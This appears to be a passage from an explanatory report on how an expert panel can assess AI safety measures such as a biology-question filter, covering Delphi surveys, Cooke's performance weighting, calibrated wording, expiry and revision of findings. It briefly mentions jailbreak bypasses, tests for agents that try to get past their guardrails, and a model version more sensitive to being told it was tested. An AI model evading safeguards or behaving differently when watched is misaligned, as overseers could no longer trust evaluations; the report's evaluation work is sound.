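The Delphi method collects such numbers without letting the most senior person set them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. For the filter, each member would privately send the secretariat an estimate with reasons. The secretariat would circulate these without names, and members could then revise their estimates. Sometimes a disagreement disappears when members discover that they had read "usable answer" differently, and if it remains, the panel at least knows the reasons for it.

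The largest recent example on AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Before each new round, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons behind them. For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, the researchers declared consensus only if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent equalled the median.

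Experts agreed far more often at the ends of the scale. Consensus was reached on 81 per cent of items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This is partly arithmetic, because a median of 5 out of 5 means that at least half the answers are 5, whereas a median of 3 does not mean that half the answers are 3. A panel that adopts a consensus rule should check how often ordinary disagreement would satisfy it by chance.

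Delphi panels can also appear to converge because people leave. Of Saeri's 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. Imagine five members who put a filter's effectiveness at 95, 90, 85, 80 and 20 per cent. If the last one leaves, the range narrows from 75 points to 15, even though nobody has changed their mind. The panel should publish the last estimate of anyone who drops out. Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a group of nine, because the others will recognise a member who keeps raising the same subject, such as vaccine researchers.

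### Weighting by past accuracy

Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, uses a test to distinguish members who are usually right from those who are usually wrong, which neither voting nor Delphi does. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used the method and describes the procedure. Alongside the real questions, experts answer calibration (or "seed") questions to which only the analysts know the answers. For each question, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.

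The analysts score two things. Calibration measures whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges as often as it should. If the ranges are meant to catch the truth nine times in ten, they should catch about 18 answers out of 20, and an expert who catches only 12 is badly overconfident. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, because anyone can be right by saying that a filter stops between 0 and 100 per cent of attacks. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, divided by the total for all experts:

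weight = (calibration × information) ÷ sum of the same product for every expert

In this invented case, three experts estimate the chance that a measure works.

| Expert | Chance that it works | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 60% | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 30% | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, the combined estimate is (90 + 60 + 30) ÷ 3, or 60 per cent. With Cooke's weights it is:

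0.1 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 9 + 18 + 18 = 45 per cent

Expert A gave the narrowest ranges and would have sounded the most authoritative in a meeting, but they missed the truth too often. If the commissioning body adopts any measure that is more likely than not to work, the choice of weights reverses its decision. A panel should therefore publish both figures. (The full method combines whole ranges of possible values, not single percentages.)

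Whether the weights improve accuracy depends on how one tests them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison across 45 cases, in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 but beat both equal weights and the single best expert in only 27. The paper also criticizes the comparison for scoring the results with the same formula that sets the weights. It adds that the comparison used the same questions that the weights came from, so it did not test how well the weights work on new questions.

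A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and scores them on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies, and performance weights still scored better in 26. The advantage is smaller but probably real, though Cooke was again assessing his own method with his own score. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems* (2026) applied the weights to groups of language models and found them the best balanced option, though not the best on every measure. They helped most when some of the models were unreliable.

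The practical difficulty is finding good seed questions. For the filter, the panel can draw on its own archive, for example by asking how many of a set of 500 attacks got past last year's version. Every trial the panel runs supplies questions for the next group of members. A committee convened for one report would not have this source. But ten questions about the same filter are not ten independent tests of an expert. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for seed questions that are related in this way.

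For the training method, an expert's good record on old filters may be weak evidence of how well they will judge future models. The most relevant seed questions are the forecasts about each new model, described earlier. Until the panel has these forecasts for several generations of models, it should weight its experts equally and say so.

### What surveys have found about safety measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) was an early survey of expert opinion on many AI safety measures at once. The 76 experts said how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

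| Measure | Share who agreed, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

At least 91 per cent of respondents considered each measure technically feasible. They most often doubted identity checks on customers, which 9 per cent thought infeasible, and unlearning, which 8 per cent did. The researchers recommended eight measures. Of these, only filtering was the kind of measure that a panel like this one would mainly assess. The others were audits, reporting, whistleblower protection and similar arrangements.

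The "84 per cent" is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, not a success rate. It would be the same whether they all believed that filters reduce a risk by a tenth or by nine-tenths. Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the answers too optimistic, and that they did not fully consider costs.

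The sample is another weakness. The researchers approached 303 people in August 2024, and a quarter completed the survey. People from industry, who are the most likely to know how a filter affects a working service, made up 17.2 per cent of those approached but only 7.9 per cent (six people) of those who answered. Three of the six authors belonged to a campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute. The published list gives the same description for two measures, sharing safety cases and transparent governance, so their ratings are hard to compare.

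In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the study, the median answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if closed models were also protected against jailbreaks and companies that make DNA were legally required to screen their customers and orders.

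By the formula used for the filter, protecting the models and checking DNA orders would together be 1 − 0.4/1.25, or 68 per cent, effective. A panel can use an answer like this because it has a stated risk, a baseline and a date. However, it doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, and the experts had no trial to base it on.

The 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues covers many more risks but is less specific about safety measures. It compared a world without new measures to one with "pragmatic" measures, and left participants to imagine what those were. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent without new measures and about 12 per cent with them. Nobody can tell which measures participants had in mind, and the researchers call for a separate Delphi study on how well particular measures work.

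### How experts misjudge AI

Most experts in the 2025 study expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The same thing had happened before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them subject experts and some "superforecasters" with a strong record of predicting events. By mid-2025, 38 of their questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI's scores on three well-known tests, and that the superforecasters were further off. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all subjects. *Experts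 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey in April and May 2026, in which experts had again raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months.

Another result suggests that a panel should not adjust every estimate of AI's abilities upwards. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a study in which 77 people predicted the results of a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices attempted three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus, some with language models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the others with only the internet.

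| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about the work made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the result is a good reason to test experts' accuracy before trusting their numbers.

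Experts have underestimated how soon models would achieve high test scores and, at least once, assumed too readily that such abilities would help a novice in the lab. A panel should therefore ask separately when models will be able to answer the test questions and how much the answers would help someone. A finding that depends on models not yet being able to do something should expire early.

Careless questions also cause errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's long-running expert panel once asked members what share of their colleagues would choose each of several scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post, objects that the institute then reported the shares as probabilities. A member who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of colleagues will choose a scenario gives the same answer, 30 per cent, as one who is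 99 per cent sure. The objection seems right, and testing the questions on a few members first would catch most such mistakes.

### A finding on the filter

With its members' estimates combined, the panel can write the finding. For the invented filter, it might read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Compared with the chatbot's own refusals, the filter cuts usable answers to dangerous biology questions by 95 per cent on a single attempt (plausible range 92 to 97) |
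| Conditions | Attackers without laboratory training, using ordinary paid accounts, in English; the company runs the chatbot on its own computers |
| Evidence grade | 4 out of 5: outsiders designed the attacks, adapted them and graded the answers, but no second body has repeated the trial |
| Cost | About $16 million a year for one large service, including 500 harmless questions wrongly refused each day |
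| Availability | Services with more than ten million users can install it within six months; most small services cannot |
| Confidence | Very likely (at least 90 per cent) to stop nine usable answers in ten today; about as likely as not (33 to 66 per cent) to do so in a year |
| Dissent | One member of nine expects a published bypass within three months and would have the finding expire then |
| Expiry | Six months after publication, or when the company replaces the underlying model |
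| Early review | More than 10 of 100 monthly test requests get through, or anyone demonstrates a universal jailbreak |

A dissent is useful when it is specific enough to be proved wrong. A vague statement such as "One member has reservations about the filter" protects the member's reputation without helping anyone. The panel should also write one sentence that contains the claim, its main condition and its expiry date, and allow the sponsor to quote only that sentence. Otherwise the sponsor could advertise a figure such as "95 per cent" without the condition, or long after the finding has expired.

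The evidence grade is separate from the confidence because experts can reach the same confidence with very different amounts of evidence. Three experts who have seen no trial might put a measure's chance of working at 45 per cent, and so might three who have seen ten trials with mixed results. A minister who could fund more research should do so in the first case but might choose not to in the second.

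### Choosing the words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be invaded that year. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had agreed on the phrase, but when he asked what probability they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Calibrated wording assigns a defined range of probabilities to each phrase that expresses likelihood. In the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent, and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66 per cent. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took these terms to be less extreme than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced this misreading, so the finding on the filter includes both.

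A single adjective can also turn a finding into a recommendation. The United Nations calls its panel's work "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". "The filter is adequate" is prescriptive, as it would be with "safe", "acceptable" or "sufficient", because somebody has to decide how much protection is enough. The panel can say that the filter meets a threshold if it names the threshold and who set it, as in "The filter meets the ministry's requirement of 90 per cent." It could keep a short list of banned words and have somebody outside the drafting group search for them.

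The standard for good evidence also depends on the decision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that enforcing a risk threshold may call for cautious upper estimates, while choosing between measures may need only a rough ranking. Two models of a risk could disagree tenfold about the expected damage and still agree that the filter does more good than identity checks. The panel could then publish the ranking with some confidence and leave out the damage figures.

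### How often to report

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was in use by June 2026, and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 had come out by November. That is a new version about every two and a half months. The table compares this pace with the cycles of existing and proposed bodies.

| Body | Cycle | Versions per cycle at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty's panels | Joint synthesis every four years | About 19 |
| UN scientific panel | Annual report, with briefs when it chooses | About 5 |
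| *International AI Safety Report* | Roughly annual, with shorter updates between editions | About 5 |
| Working groups in the Oxford proposal | Report every six months | 2 or 3 |
| Hassabis's standards body | Tests revised every quarter | About 1 |

The Ozone Secretariat can wait four years for a synthesis because a chemical's effect on ozone changes little in that time, though TEAP answers smaller questions every year. The safety report found that a year between editions was too long for AI and issued two updates in late 2025. Hassabis's plan, as Business Standard reports it, would revise the tests themselves every quarter. Those tests would cover cyber and biological threats and agents that try to get past their guardrails.

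Of the revision cycles considered here, only a quarterly one is frequent enough to keep up with changes in the models. To keep its results comparable, the panel could leave half of each test unchanged for a year and replace the other half every quarter.

A fixed calendar doesn't suit individual findings, because some versions differ little from the last while others change in important ways. Fable 5.2, for example, turned out to be much more sensitive than Fable 5.1 to being told it was being tested. The annual report can describe general trends, but each finding needs its own expiry date.

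### Revising a finding

Short expiry dates create a lot of work. In the earlier example, two biologists took 20 working days to grade one full trial, so in a year of 220 working days they can grade 11. If every finding lasts six months, each needs two trials a year. The pair could then keep five findings up to date and grade one trial of a new measure. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop had similar worries that the people who model and evaluate AI risks had too few resources to keep up.

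A small monthly check can reduce the number of full trials the panel needs. Suppose testers send 100 dangerous requests that the chatbot would answer with the filter off. A filter that is still 95 per cent effective lets about five through. More than ten would get through by chance in about one month in 87, so the alarm in the finding would go off falsely about once every seven years. If the filter had weakened to 80 per cent, the alarm would go off in 99 per cent of months. It is less likely to catch a small decline, and at 90 per cent effectiveness it would go off in about four months out of ten.

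When an alarm does go off, members may overreact. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts can give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure, and describes Bayesian methods for combining earlier judgment with new data. Say the panel was 85 per cent sure that the filter still let only 5 per cent of these requests through, and thought that otherwise the rate had risen to 20 per cent. This month 12 of the 100 succeed. That is about 4.5 times as likely if the filter has weakened, so the probability that it still works as published becomes:

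(0.85 ÷ 4.5) ÷ (0.85 ÷ 4.5 + 0.15) ≈ 56 per cent

The panel should suspend the finding and run a full trial, but it doesn't yet have grounds to announce that the filter has failed. After the trial it can renew the finding, narrow its conditions or withdraw it. It should leave the old text online with the date and reason for the change, because companies will have relied on it when they installed the filter.

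Old findings also show how accurate the panel has been. If the panel gave each of ten measures an 80 per cent chance of lasting until its expiry date, about eight should have lasted. Ten findings are too few to judge its accuracy firmly, because even a perfectly calibrated panel would see six or fewer measures last about one time in eight. After 50 findings the record would start to be informative, and members who had been reliably right could get more weight.

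### Which measures to take first

The panel has time for only a few trials a year, so it has to turn most sponsors away. Saeri and colleagues produced their severity ratings partly to guide such choices, but their top five risks are almost tied, with average severity between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The risks differ more in their estimated chance of catastrophe without new measures, which is 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.8 per cent for false information.

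If the panel chose risks by severity alone, it would start with the worst one even if no measure against it were ready to assess. The panel could also look for neglected risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the Delphi results with American federal documents to find risks that worry experts but are barely covered in the documents. A panel could do the same with its own list of findings.

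It should also ask whether anybody would act differently after reading the result. If every large service already has a filter and will keep it, a trial changes little. A rough score could combine these considerations:

priority = chance that the finding changes a decision × harm at stake ÷ weeks of work

With invented numbers, and harm on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Measure | Chance of changing a decision | Harm at stake | Weeks of work | Priority |
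|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 40% | 50 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Training method | 10% | 100 | 25 | 0.4 |
| Watermark for images | 30% | 5 | 5 | 0.3 |

The filter ranks first by a wide margin, and doubling or halving any one number would not change that. The order of the other two is much less certain.

If the panel followed only the formula, it would postpone the training method forever, because there will always be another filter that is quicker to test. The panel can learn to judge such methods only by trying, so it should set aside perhaps a fifth of its time for them, whatever their score. It should also publish the queue with the reasons for each place in it, so that a sponsor who has waited a year can see whether others have jumped ahead.
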